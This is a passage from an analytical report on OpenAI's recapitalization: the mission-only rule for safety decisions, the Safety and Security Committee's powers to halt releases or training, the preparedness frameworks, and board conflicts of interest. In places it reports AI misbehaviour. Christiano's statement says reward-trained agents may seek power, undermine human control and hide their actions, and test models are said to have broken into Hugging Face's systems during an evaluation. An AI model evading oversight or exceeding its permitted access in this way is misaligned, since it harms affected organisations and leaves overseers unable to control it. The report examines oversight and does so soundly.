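The nonprofit's board also lost its exclusive say over when OpenAI has reached AGI. Declaring AGI would have effectively ended the partnership with Microsoft. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* (2025) reports that an independent panel of experts must now verify any such declaration. Microsoft keeps its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first. A panel is probably a fairer judge than a board with money at stake, but the nonprofit gave up considerable bargaining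 power over Microsoft, its largest investor.

The California memorandum does not mention this change, the end of the profit caps, or the old promise that the nonprofit would govern AGI. It records that Bonta relied on OpenAI's representation that the deal was fair or reasonable to the nonprofit "from a financial point of view".

Not For Private Gain was unsure whether the attorneys general had gained or lost power over OpenAI. Their legal authority covers the nonprofit, which now controls less of the business, so their authority reaches less of it too. But they can now hold OpenAI to specific commitments as well as general duties, and the regular meetings may lead them to use powers they had not been using.

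### First reactions

OpenAI and the two attorneys general presented the outcome as a success for the mission. Taylor wrote that OpenAI had made "several changes" after talks with them and was better as a result. He claimed that the new structure had the strongest "mission-focused governance" in the industry. Bonta said he had won concessions that would prioritise safety and keep charitable assets for their intended purpose, and Jennings said OpenAI had committed to a structure that required "primacy for safety and security". Delaware's Senator Chris Coons was "thrilled" (Office of Senator Chris Coons, *Senator Coons statement on Delaware agreement with OpenAI*, 2025).

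Musk's lead lawyer, Marc Toberoff, wanted the courts to undo the restructuring. Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025) quotes him as saying that the attorneys general could not "sanitize" unlawful conduct through "a hastily arranged deal". The formal notice did come late, but the deal resulted from reviews that had lasted more than a year, so "hastily" seems a poor description.

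Former employees who had fought the original plan welcomed parts of the final one. Page Hedley, who helped to organise Not For Private Gain's letters, saw some good in the mission-only rule and the committee's power to halt releases. Todor Markov thought the outcome was better than he had expected because the Foundation's directors still had a duty to the mission that the attorneys general could enforce. In a November statement, their coalition called the result "inherently contrary" to OpenAI's charitable mission, but much better than the first plan, which would have taken away nearly everything. In September 2026 it called the restructuring "a major loss for the public".

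CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* reported more scepticism among California's nonprofits. The EyesOnOpenAI coalition had wanted OpenAI to transfer the charity's assets to an independent nonprofit. It cited the precedent of Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit health insurer that moved assets into a for-profit subsidiary in the 1990s and later gave more than $3 billion in stock to two foundations. Aguilar said nothing in the deal suggested that the for-profit's influence over the nonprofit had meaningfully changed. Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, thought the deal set out a "pretty active role" for the safety committee, but said much would depend on its members.

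The harshest criticism came from Robert Weissman, co-president of the consumer group Public Citizen. He called the nonprofit's control "illusory," saying there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. In Public Citizen's *New OpenAI Restructuring Subordinating Nonprofit to For-profit is 'Impermissible'*, he cited the rushed release of the video generator Sora 2 and the announcement that ChatGPT would produce erotica. He expected the Foundation to leave its powers unused while its shares and special voting rights protected management from other shareholders. He urged the attorneys general to dissolve the nonprofit and give its resources, including the value of its control, to new charities.

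Weissman's objection is about how directors behave, so longer conditions wouldn't have answered it. His evidence was weaker than he made it sound, because the nonprofit could have restrained the company without the public knowing. Kolter testified in May 2026 that his committee had twice formally asked for models to be delayed. Weissman's remedy is also incomplete, because he did not say who should control OpenAI after the nonprofit was gone. If the new charities received only the value of that control, someone else would have to buy it.

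## When must directors put the mission before profit?

In May 2025, OpenAI's critics asked the attorneys general to make the new company put the mission first in every decision. The critics got this only for safety and security issues. On other issues, its directors follow the ordinary rule for a public benefit corporation, which leaves them a lot of freedom.

### The ordinary rule

Section 365 of Delaware's corporation law (*Duties of directors*, Delaware Code, 2024) requires OpenAI's directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company, and the public benefit, but it sets no weights. Fried and Reiter (2026) point out in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* that directors could give profit a third of the weight, or give it 20 percent and the other two considerations 40 percent each.

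Under the safe harbor in Section 365(b), a balancing decision satisfies a director's duty if the director was informed, had no personal stake in it, and did not choose something that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".

No court had applied this to a public benefit corporation until July 29, 2026, when a Delaware judge, Nathan Cook, decided *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.*, a case about MPower Financing, which lends to international students. According to the opinion (Cook, 2026), two of MPower's lenders offered it money it urgently needed, on terms that would raise their stake from about 25 percent to nearly 85 percent. The lenders could convert their loans into shares at $2.25 each, though investors had paid $15.50 in 2021. Three independent directors approved the deal. Holders of more than half the stock had asked for a shareholder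 vote and didn't get one, and some shareholders sued.

When directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation sell control of it, they must seek the best price for shareholders. Cook ruled that directors of a public benefit corporation have no such duty, because it would conflict with their duty to balance the three interests. He left open whether courts should still examine these sales more closely than other decisions. The shareholders' claim failed either way, because they complained that the directors didn't search hard enough for a better deal, which concerns only one of the three interests, and offered no facts suggesting that the directors ignored the other two. The deal also wasn't a waste of the company's assets, which would mean that MPower got essentially nothing in return.

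Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues (2026), lawyers at Wilson Sonsini, conclude in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* that an informed, disinterested board with a rational purpose should have "significant protection and flexibility". That protection covers both a board that gives up profit for its mission and one that gives its mission very little weight.

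### The exception for safety and security

Under Article III of the company's certificate, which Fried and Reiter quote, the board "must solely consider the Mission" on safety and security issues related to OpenAI, and may not consider shareholders' financial interests "or any other interest". On these issues, the board therefore can't weigh employees' jobs or customers' convenience either, unless they bear on whether AGI benefits humanity.

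Under section 141(a) of the corporation law, a board directs the corporation's business unless the law or the certificate provides otherwise. The California memorandum describes the mission-only rule as consistent with that section, presumably because OpenAI used that exception to limit what its board may consider.

This rule may conflict with Delaware law, which a certificate can't contradict, because section 365 requires the board to consider shareholders' financial interests. OpenAI's lawyers seem to have anticipated the objection, since Article III introduces the rule by stating that the board has already "considered the appropriate balance". On this reading, OpenAI did the balancing once, in advance, and gave those interests no weight in any safety decision. It is uncertain whether a court would accept this argument, because Cook's case involved no such provision.

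The table compares the two duties with the one that applied before the recapitalization.

| | Capped-profit company, 2019–2025 | Since October 2025, on safety and security | Since October 2025, on everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must directors consider? | The mission, ahead of any profit | The mission alone | The mission, the people affected and shareholders' money |
| May they give up profit for the mission? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
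| Must they do so when the two conflict? | Yes | Yes | No |

Fried and Reiter emphasise the middle row because they are writing mainly about the risk to investors. Directors could sacrifice profit under the old structure and still can, so the two structures look much the same to an investor. The bottom row matters more for the public. In November 2023, an OpenAI executive told the nonprofit's directors that their duty could not be to let the company die, and one director replied that the company's destruction could be consistent with the mission. Today a company director could be legally obliged to reach that conclusion only on a safety or security issue.

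### What counts as a safety and security issue?

Neither the certificate nor the conditions set by the two attorneys general define the term. Paragraph 8 of the California memorandum comes closest to a definition, applying the rule to "all actions and decisions" that members of the Safety and Security Committee take in that role. The litigator Tyler Whitmer told 80,000 Hours that the committee can arguably decide for itself what falls within its purview. If he is right, the committee could bring almost any decision under the mission-only rule by taking it up. But its stated job is to oversee safety and security in developing and deploying models, and a shareholder could argue that it had gone beyond that.

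Fried and Reiter expect the rule to apply widely, because many AI projects raise some safety issue. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI had not publicly explained how it interprets the phrase by September 2026. The interpretation determines the outcome of some decisions but makes little difference to others.

Suppose tests show that a new model can help amateurs break into company networks, and that its safeguards often fail. If the mission-only rule applies to any decision, it applies to whether to release this model. Managers would propose the release, the committee could halt it, and any company directors who voted on it could consider only the mission, not the money investors would lose from a delay.

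They could still approve it, though, because the mission-only rule limits the reasons directors can give more than the decisions they can reach. The mission is for AGI to benefit all of humanity, which is broader than safety. A director might argue that the model would help more defenders than attackers, that a delay would let a less careful rival take the lead, or even that OpenAI needs the revenue to pay for research the mission depends on. Cook restates the rule that directors of ordinary corporations may look after employees or customers only as a means of benefiting shareholders. The mission-only rule may permit the reverse, with directors pursuing revenue as a means of benefiting humanity.

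Cutting the price of a model already on sale is normally a business decision. Managers make it, or the company's board does if enough money is at stake, and the ordinary balance applies. Suppose the directors score a price cut at −10 for shareholders, +6 for the people affected and +5 for the mission. With equal weights the total is slightly positive (+0.3), so they cut the price. If they give profit 60 percent of the weight and the others 20 percent each, the total is −3.8 and they leave the price alone. Boards don't use numerical scores like this, but the law would protect either choice. Before 2025, the directors would have had to choose the price that best served the mission, and investors' losses would have mattered only if OpenAI needed the money for its work.

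A price cut can also raise a safety issue. If criminals use a model to automate attacks, a lower price lets them run more copies of it. And if OpenAI paid for the cut by monitoring its models less, the mission-only rule should apply to the decision to monitor less, whatever rule applied to the price.

Lobbying against a safety law is much harder to classify. The mission-only rule doesn't explicitly cover it, so the ordinary balance probably applies and the company's executives decide. There is a decent argument that the rule should apply, because a law requiring safety tests would govern how OpenAI develops and releases its models, which makes opposing it hard to separate from safety. But the committee oversees the company's own practices, and lobbying is meant to change the rules for a whole industry. Directors could classify the lobbying as safety or public policy depending on whether they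 supported the law, and the published documents don't settle the question.

A military contract involves both kinds of decision. Its price and length are business terms, which executives can negotiate under the ordinary rule. Supplying a model without some of its usual safeguards is a deployment decision, so the mission-only rule ought to apply and the committee could claim a right to approve the terms. OpenAI has a contract with the Pentagon, and Not For Private Gain has asked the company to disclose whether the committee reviewed that contract. If the committee didn't, OpenAI presumably interprets "safety and security" narrowly.

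### Does the rule bind Altman as chief executive?

The mission-only rule is addressed to the "Board of Directors", and Altman is both a director and an officer. The passage that Fried and Reiter quote mentions officers only in a clause that protects them from liability for complying with the rule or helping others comply. In May 2025, Not For Private Gain had asked for a certificate under which both officers and directors would owe their primary duty to the mission.

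The rule therefore binds Altman when he votes on a release at a board meeting. It doesn't expressly bind him when, as chief executive, he sets a launch date or decides how many people work on safety testing. If he is cautious, the rule protects him from investors' complaints.

A lawyer could argue that the rule binds the chief executive indirectly. Delaware courts hold officers to the same fiduciary duties as directors. Executives also act under the board's direction, and a board that may not weigh profit can hardly authorise its chief executive to do so. This seems right where the board has delegated a safety decision to him, but there is little law to support it. *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations*, by the law firm Weil, describes case law on the duties of these companies' directors and officers as scarce, and the claim that Cook dismissed was against directors. OpenAI's board could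 remove most of the doubt by ordering its executives to apply the rule themselves.

The gap matters because employees make many safety decisions that no director sees. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to the tests on June 27 and advised that stopping them "was not required". Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the committee knew about the earlier problems.

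### Who could complain?

Under section 367 of the Delaware Code (2023), shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty only if together they own at least 2 percent of the company's shares. At OpenAI's March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, 2 percent was worth about $17 billion, so only a very large investor could sue alone. If OpenAI listed on a national stock exchange, the threshold would become 2 percent or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. The Foundation owns enough shares to sue, but most of the defendants would be its own directors.

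Members of the public cannot sue the directors for neglecting the mission. Under section 365(b), which PocketLaw's *Section 365 Duties of directors* reproduces, directors owe no duty to people on account of their interest in the public benefit. (The attorneys general can act through their authority over the Foundation and the conditions that OpenAI accepted.)

It is unclear whether the 2 percent threshold applies to a suit over a breach of the mission-only rule. Section 367 covers suits to enforce balancing, and a shareholder could argue that on safety issues there is nothing to balance. The same argument would remove the directors' safe harbor, which covers only decisions that involve balancing. OpenAI could reply that Article III is the result of balancing, as its opening words state. Whitmer told 80,000 Hours that a shareholder suit is now more likely to succeed because the certificate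 makes it so clear that only the mission counts on safety issues.

A shareholder lawsuit over the mission is probably still unlikely. Most investors bought their shares to make money and wouldn't sue to stop a profitable release. Fried and Reiter note that the certificate also shields directors from paying damages unless they had a conflict of interest, so a shareholder who won might get only a court order.

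Proving what directors had in mind would be harder still. MPower's shareholders argued that no balancing had taken place because the record showed no sign of it. Cook refused to infer this and pointed out that the shareholders could have asked to inspect the company's books before suing. An OpenAI shareholder who inspected the books might find minutes that discussed only humanity's benefit. Not For Private Gain expresses hope that the attorneys general will require the committee to document its reasons for important decisions. This would make a breach harder to hide, though a director worried about revenue could leave that concern out.

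### How much difference does the rule make?

Not For Private Gain regards the mission-only rule as the most important concession that the attorneys general won, partly because it stops directors from considering shareholders' interests on safety issues. Under the ordinary rule, a director could justify a risky release by saying that the danger was modest and the benefit to shareholders enormous, and section 365 would probably protect that decision. A director who gave the same justification on a safety issue now would be admitting a breach. A cautious director can also tell colleagues who bring up lost sales that they aren't allowed to weigh shareholders' losses.

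The rule does less for directors who already want to be careful. Shareholders could never legally require a public benefit corporation to make a dangerous release, because the safe harbor already protected directors who turned down profit for a good reason. But directors under commercial pressure often want an excuse to make such a release, and the rule stops them from using shareholders' interests as one.

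Fried and Reiter worry that directors with such a broad mandate might do too much. They compare OpenAI with Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker, whose independent directors had the power to protect its social mission against its owner, Unilever. In 2021 those directors decided to end the licence to sell its ice cream in Israel. Unilever faced boycotts and lawsuits, and in 2022 it let the Israeli licensee sell the ice cream there permanently. The directors' decision had hurt investors and led to the opposite of what the directors wanted.

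Even so, Fried and Reiter doubt that OpenAI's directors will do anything similar soon. Rivals are close enough that holding back OpenAI's models would bring the public less benefit, and engineers could take an abandoned project to another company. Fried and Reiter think the directors may well be tempted to put profit or growth first. The vagueness of "safety and security" would make that easier, because the company's managers are usually the first to decide whether a launch raises a safety issue or is just another product decision. As a simple remedy, Not For Private Gain suggests that OpenAI publish the part of its contract with the Foundation that sets out what the committee must approve.

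## What can the Safety and Security Committee stop?

The Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of an OpenAI model even if Altman has approved the release and the model has passed all of the company's own tests. Its power over earlier work, such as training or testing a model, is much less certain. The two documents that would settle the question were still unpublished in September 2026.

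### A committee that Altman once led

OpenAI created the committee in May 2024. Roth reported in *OpenAI has a new safety team* that Altman led it with directors Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman, and that its job was to make recommendations. The chief executive was therefore helping to judge the safety practices of the company he ran. Peters reported in *Former head of NSA joins OpenAI board* that Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency until that February, joined the committee in June.

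In September 2024, the nonprofit's directors, including Altman, signed the resolution that defines the committee's authority. A day later, OpenAI announced that the committee would become an independent oversight body, and The Verge reported that Altman was no longer a member. Kolter has chaired the committee since then.

The Verge compared the new committee to Meta's Oversight Board, which can make binding rulings on some of Meta's content decisions, but noted that none of the Oversight Board's members are Meta directors. OpenAI's committee consists entirely of directors. This makes it less independent than an outside panel, but its members have a director's legal powers and duties.

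In an update for the February 2025 Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) said the committee oversaw major releases and could delay one "until safety concerns are resolved".

### Christiano's reasons for joining

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the committee in September 2026. D'Angelo, Seligman and Nakasone still sit on the Foundation's board and presumably on the committee, which would give it five members, including Kolter.

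Christiano worked at OpenAI until 2021 and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training chatbots using people's judgments of their answers. TechCrunch (2026) reported that he later founded the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to tell whether a model could threaten its developers. He also worked at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body. The OpenAI Foundation announced that he would be a non-voting observer on the company's board, as Kolter is.

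Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, wrote that AI developers, including OpenAI, were not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over the next three. He described these numbers as subjective, but they imply that he expects the annual risk to grow. A constant risk of 4 percent a year would come to about 11.5 percent over three years, so reaching 15 percent would take an average of about 6 percent a year in the second and third years.

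Christiano's argument starts from the possibility that AI systems will soon do all of the research that improves AI. OpenAI had predicted that this might be possible within 18 months, and he thinks it could take from several months to several years. Better models could then do better research, which would produce still better models. He thinks six months of this could bring more progress in algorithms than the nearly ten years since researchers invented the Transformer, the design behind today's language models.

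Developers train AI agents to maximize reward. Christiano worries that this could lead agents to seek power, undermine human control and hide what they have done, and he thinks recent incidents show the risk is more than theoretical. If developers build superintelligence without better alignment methods, he expects that humanity will permanently lose control of it and that most people could die.

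He joined because he thinks OpenAI could reduce this risk significantly if it "rises to the occasion". He thinks developers can slow down when necessary, share evidence about the risks and work toward common standards without waiting for governments, although governments will eventually have to coordinate. He wrote that by joining he was neither endorsing nor criticising OpenAI's safety practices, and that the world should judge the company by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify.

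Almost everything Christiano fears could happen before OpenAI releases the model involved. A model that automates AI research would do that work inside the company. If he is right, the committee's power over training and internal use matters more than its power over releases.

### Three powers on paper

Under paragraphs 8 to 11 of OpenAI's memorandum with the California Attorney General, the committee has the power to halt a release and the contractual right to approve the company's actions on safety and security. It also oversees the "safety and security processes and practices" of the Foundation and the businesses the Foundation controls, in the development and deployment of models.

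The committee has both a right to approve and a power to halt, but the memorandum doesn't list the actions that need approval. If an action needs approval, the company has to wait until the committee agrees. Where the committee only has a power to halt, the company can go ahead unless the committee objects.

The power to halt a release is clearer, because paragraph 11 extends it to cases where "the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release". The thresholds are in OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). It covers only severe harm, defined as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracks three kinds of capability that could cause such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A chatbot that encouraged some teenagers to harm themselves could pass every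 test in the framework, but the committee could still stop its release.

The committee could also stop OpenAI from weakening its safeguards in response to a competitor, even when the framework allows it. The framework lets OpenAI do so if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

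### How a release decision reaches the committee

Suppose OpenAI has trained a model that can carry out cyberattacks on reasonably well-defended networks from start to finish. Under the April 2025 version of the framework, a decision to release it goes through six steps.

1. Staff run automated tests on the model, using its most capable settings and a version that hardly ever refuses dangerous requests. They put the results in a Capabilities Report.
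2. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders, reads the report and decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. "High" means that it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and "Critical" means that it could create a new kind of threat with no precedent. The group can ask for deeper testing first. This model would count as High.
3. Staff write a Safeguards Report on how the model could cause severe harm, how well the planned safeguards work, and how much risk remains.
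4. The Safety Advisory Group recommends releasing the model, testing the safeguards further, or changing the safeguards or the terms of the release.
5. Altman, or someone he designates, makes the decision. He can accept the remaining risk, and he can act without the group, which has no power to "filibuster".
6. The committee can review the decision and demand reports. If necessary, the board can reverse the decision or order a different course.

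Everyone involved in the first five steps works for Altman. Under the framework, the chief executive or his delegate appoints the Safety Advisory Group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, who makes the group's final decisions. The group can advise Altman against a decision but can't block it.

The framework is vague about the sixth step. It gives the committee "visibility" into the process, but doesn't require the company to wait for the committee before releasing anything. It assigns "all final decisions" to management, while TechCrunch said the committee has the final say over releases. Both can be right if Altman's decision is final within the company and the committee can overturn it. The framework is unclear partly because it predates the recapitalization. Not For Private Gain complained in September 2026 that the framework mentioned neither the two separate boards nor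 the committee's power to halt a release.

### Two formal requests for delay

The best evidence of how this works in practice is Kolter's sworn testimony on May 12, 2026, in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Not For Private Gain quotes the transcript. Besides the two formal requests for delay, Kolter described many other occasions when the committee had asked questions or wanted more data "prior to final review", which also delayed the model. He said nobody had pushed back.

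This is good evidence that the committee does more than receive reports. It also suggests that OpenAI normally waits for the committee's final review before a release, because otherwise a request for data would probably not delay it. In practice, the committee seems to have something close to the approval right in the memorandum.

Kolter's account is weaker evidence that the committee would stop something OpenAI badly wanted to release. He described requests and delays, but no release that the committee had prevented altogether. The public doesn't know which models he meant, how long the delays lasted, or whether they came before or after the recapitalization. Altman may not have pushed back because he respects the committee, or because it has asked only for delays he didn't much mind. A two-week wait for more test results would be much easier to accept than the loss of a flagship product.

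### What the committee knows

The committee can delay a model by asking questions only if its members know what to ask, and most of their information comes from management. Company staff run the tests and write both reports. The committee can demand more, but it can't easily demand a report on a problem it has never heard of, and it might not learn of a warning that staff had dismissed as unimportant.

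Kolter can also get information as an observer on the company's board. Paragraph 10 of the California memorandum lets him attend the board's committee meetings too, and entitles him to all the information the board regularly gets, plus anything else it receives about safety and security. The board therefore can't withhold this information from him, but he may still not learn what management hasn't told the board.

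In August 2026 a dispute arose over whether OpenAI still had its preparedness team, which assesses the worst risks. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, described a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July. OpenAI denied this and said the team remained. The answer matters to the committee because its reviews depend on the quality of those risk assessments.

Employees can also raise concerns, and the framework lets them request a summary of a model's test results. But in October 2026, safety researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni warned the committee in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that it was losing this source of information. OpenAI had fired them the previous week. They wrote that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak, and that staff could no longer tell which contacts with outside experts the company allowed. OpenAI accused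 the three of a "breach of trust", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. They denied leaking to the press and said they had worked within the norms of the time.

Outsiders can't easily judge who is right about the dismissals. But the warning could be correct even if OpenAI had good reasons to fire all three, because employees who don't know those reasons may keep quiet.

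Outside experts could make the committee less dependent on management. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would work on site to evaluate OpenAI's model alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found that the pilot appeared much more restrictive. The program still gives the committee a chance to hear from people whose careers don't depend on Altman.

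### A stronger framework and a weaker one

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second policy, the Frontier Governance Framework, to show how it complies with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Not For Private Gain called it a "watered-down version" of the Preparedness Framework. The table draws largely on that group's comparison.

| | Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) |
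|---|---|---|
| Which models does it cover? | Frontier models that OpenAI plans to release, and significant agents that it uses only internally | Mainly released models |
| What happens when a model reaches a Critical level? | OpenAI halts development until it has specified adequate safeguards | No commitment to halt |
| Do outsiders test models and safeguards? | Yes, if OpenAI thinks it necessary and suitable testers are available | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" |
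| Who judges thresholds and safeguards? | The Safety Advisory Group | No equivalent role for the group |

The newer framework covers some internal use, but less generally than it covers releases. OpenAI applies it to internal models "in some cases", when the risk comes from a model getting around human oversight.

OpenAI has a reasonable explanation for the differences. OpenAI (2026) stated that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach and includes practices that go beyond what the law requires. A company has good reason to promise only what the law requires in a document written for regulators, because California can fine it up to $1 million for each violation of that document. Unfortunately, this means that OpenAI's promises about training and internal use are mostly in the Preparedness Framework, which it can break without paying such a fine.

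The committee's authority doesn't come from either framework, so a narrower framework wouldn't reduce it. But the framework determines much of what the committee sees, because staff write a Capabilities Report and a Safeguards Report only for the models it covers.

OpenAI began rewriting the Preparedness Framework in the summer of 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The framework needed rewriting because the 2025 version contained no standards for safeguards on a model with Critical capabilities. In that version, OpenAI said only that it would halt development until it had specified such standards, and that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level.

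On September 1, 2026, OpenAI designated Astra its first Critical model in *Path to Astra*, because with the right tools it could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without human guidance. OpenAI had not yet updated its Preparedness Framework, and it released Astra within days.

OpenAI can argue that it followed the rule on halting development, since it set out stronger safeguards for Astra and the rule doesn't say where they must appear. But the point of writing standards in advance is to stop a company from deciding what is safe enough when it already has a valuable model to sell. Not For Private Gain fairly described the safeguards as improvised.

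If TechCrunch is right that the committee had the final say, it either approved Astra's release or chose not to stop it. Its members could have insisted on a finished framework first. They may have had good reasons not to, but OpenAI hasn't explained the committee's part in the decision.

The rewriting continued through September. On the 28th, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally, this would be a "safety case", a detailed, evidence-based argument like those used in the aviation and nuclear industries. OpenAI called this an aspiration and was still working on a framework to turn it into rules. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described safeguards for research, internal use and release, and a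 review before a model moves from one stage to the next.

These changes would move formal safety decisions earlier, to the stages that worry Christiano most. They would strengthen the committee considerably if it received the safety cases and could reject them, but would add little to its power if management approved its own safety cases.

### Training, testing and internal use

OpenAI has accepted that a model can be dangerous before its release. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), it promised stronger monitoring and containment "across all stages of the training process". The Hugging Face break-in a month earlier happened during an evaluation, so the power to halt releases would not have prevented it.

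Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI must protect against misalignment before using a model with High cyber capabilities internally on a large scale. If a model reaches the Critical level in any category, OpenAI must have safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model. For AI self-improvement, the High level requires only security controls. A model reaches that level if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as a capable mid-career assistant would.

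The threshold for Critical self-improvement is also difficult to act on in time. A model can reach it either by being a superhuman research scientist or by helping OpenAI make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 (for example, in four weeks) and sustaining that pace for several months. OpenAI calls the second test a lagging indicator. A company that relied on it would go through months of the rapid acceleration that Christiano fears before its own rule required it to stop.

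The committee could step in earlier if its powers allow it. The table shows what the published texts support for each kind of activity.

| Activity | What the texts support | What is unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a new model | The committee can halt it, even if the model passes OpenAI's tests | Whether the company must always wait for approval |
| Keeping a released model on sale | The committee can require safety measures | Whether it can order OpenAI to withdraw the model |
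| Using a model only inside the company | The committee oversees safety in "deployment", and the framework treats some internal use as deployment | Whether internal use counts as a "release" that it can halt |
| Training a model | The committee oversees safety in "development" | Whether it must approve a training run, or can stop one |
| Testing an unreleased model | Testing is presumably part of "development" | Whether it must approve risky tests, or hears about them beforehand |

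Lawyers for the company could read these powers narrowly. Paragraph 11 lets the committee require measures "up to and including" halting a release, which suggests that halting a release is the strongest measure it can require. Stopping a training run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars might be more drastic, and the parties could easily have mentioned it if they had meant to include it.

The broader reading seems better to me as a matter of the text.

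The part of the 2024 resolution that the memorandum quotes gives the committee oversight of "model development and deployment", and the approval right in paragraph 9 covers the company's safety actions "as described above". A decision to continue a training run after agents have escaped their test environment is surely a safety action in model development. On this reading, the committee could stop the run by withholding its approval, without relying on paragraph 11.

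Even on the narrow reading, the committee has some influence over training. It could tell Altman that it will not approve a model's release unless the company trains it more carefully. That threat works only if OpenAI wants to sell the model, so it would have no effect on a system that OpenAI planned to keep for its own research.

The full board could also stop training, since the Preparedness Framework lets it reverse a decision and order a different course, and doesn't limit this power to releases. But OpenAI wrote that provision when it had only one board, and most members of both current boards would have to agree to stop training.

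The 2024 resolution and the contract containing the approval right would answer most of these questions. Not For Private Gain noted in September 2026 that OpenAI had not revealed whether the contractual right was still in place. A list of the decisions that need the committee's approval would be little help to an attacker, though some secrecy about security procedures is sensible. Bonta's office was due to receive a copy of the contract, so it should already know whether the committee can stop a training run.

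## How independent are the overseers of the company they oversee?

The Foundation's powers only matter if its directors are willing to use them against the company. Nine of its eleven directors also sit on the company's board, and six of those nine have business interests connected to OpenAI or its market. As far as outsiders can tell, the Foundation has no staff whose job is to help its directors oversee the company.

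### Who sits on which board

When Not For Private Gain reviewed the boards in September 2026, the Foundation had ten directors, and all of them except Kolter also sat on the company's board. Christiano then became the eleventh. The OpenAI Foundation appointed him to its own board only, and he attends the company's board as a non-voting observer. (OpenAI had promised the attorneys general a second director of this kind by late October.)

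The table shows both boards after Christiano's appointment. The last column gives the business ties that Not For Private Gain listed shortly before he joined.

| Foundation director | Background | Role on the company's board | Listed business tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bret Taylor (chair) | Runs the AI startup Sierra | Chair | Sierra builds chatbots with OpenAI's models |
| Sam Altman | The company's chief executive | Director | Investments in OpenAI's partners and suppliers, including Helion Energy and Retro Biosciences |
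| Adam D'Angelo | Runs the question-and-answer site Quora | Director | Quora's chatbot platform, Poe, is a major OpenAI customer |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Founded the investment firm Global Infrastructure Partners | Director | His firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centers |
| David Vélez | Founded and runs the digital bank Nubank | Director | Nubank is an OpenAI customer |
| Robin Vince | Runs the financial services company BNY | Director | BNY is an OpenAI customer |
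| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Former head of the Gates Foundation | Director | None listed |
| Paul Nakasone | Former head of the National Security Agency | Director | None listed |
| Nicole Seligman | Former general counsel of Sony | Director | None listed |
| Zico Kolter | Machine learning professor | Non-voting observer | None listed |
| Paul Christiano | AI safety researcher | Non-voting observer | Joined after the list |

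### Directors who would have to dismiss themselves

Suppose the company's board decides to sell its most capable model only to a few very rich customers because that earns the most money. The model is safe, so the mission-only rule doesn't apply. Delaware law would probably protect the directors' judgment that the shareholders' gain justifies the plan.

The same people then meet as the Foundation's board, where their only duty is to the mission. They have to consider whether directors who reserved a powerful AI for the rich should stay on the company's board. The answer might be no, even though approving the plan was legal. But nine of the Foundation's eleven directors would be judging their own decision, and few people would remove themselves for something they were entitled to do.

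If every Foundation director votes and a simple majority decides, dismissing a company director takes six votes. Kolter and Christiano could provide two, so at least four directors who sit on both boards would have to join them. To dismiss five of the company's nine directors, the other four would all have to vote against their colleagues. To dismiss all nine, at least four would have to vote for their own removal.

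Directors with a personal stake in a decision often step aside. If all nine did so here, only Kolter and Christiano would be left to decide. OpenAI hasn't disclosed the details of its conflict of interest policy, so outsiders don't know whether dual directors would have to step aside.

Less dramatic conflicts are probably more common. The more free staff and research the Foundation requests from the company, the more the company's other shareholders pay, and directors who sit on both boards have duties to both sides. Not For Private Gain warned in November 2025 that keeping the two roles apart would be difficult for "even the most informed and conscientious directors". It suggested that the most important test of the Foundation's board might be whether the directors could recognise that they were failing to keep the roles apart and act on it.

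### Safeguards against divided loyalty

OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general that most of the company's directors would be independent. An independent director cannot be an employee or manager, and must have "no relationship or interest that could compromise their judgment". The company's own board decides whether each director meets the second requirement.

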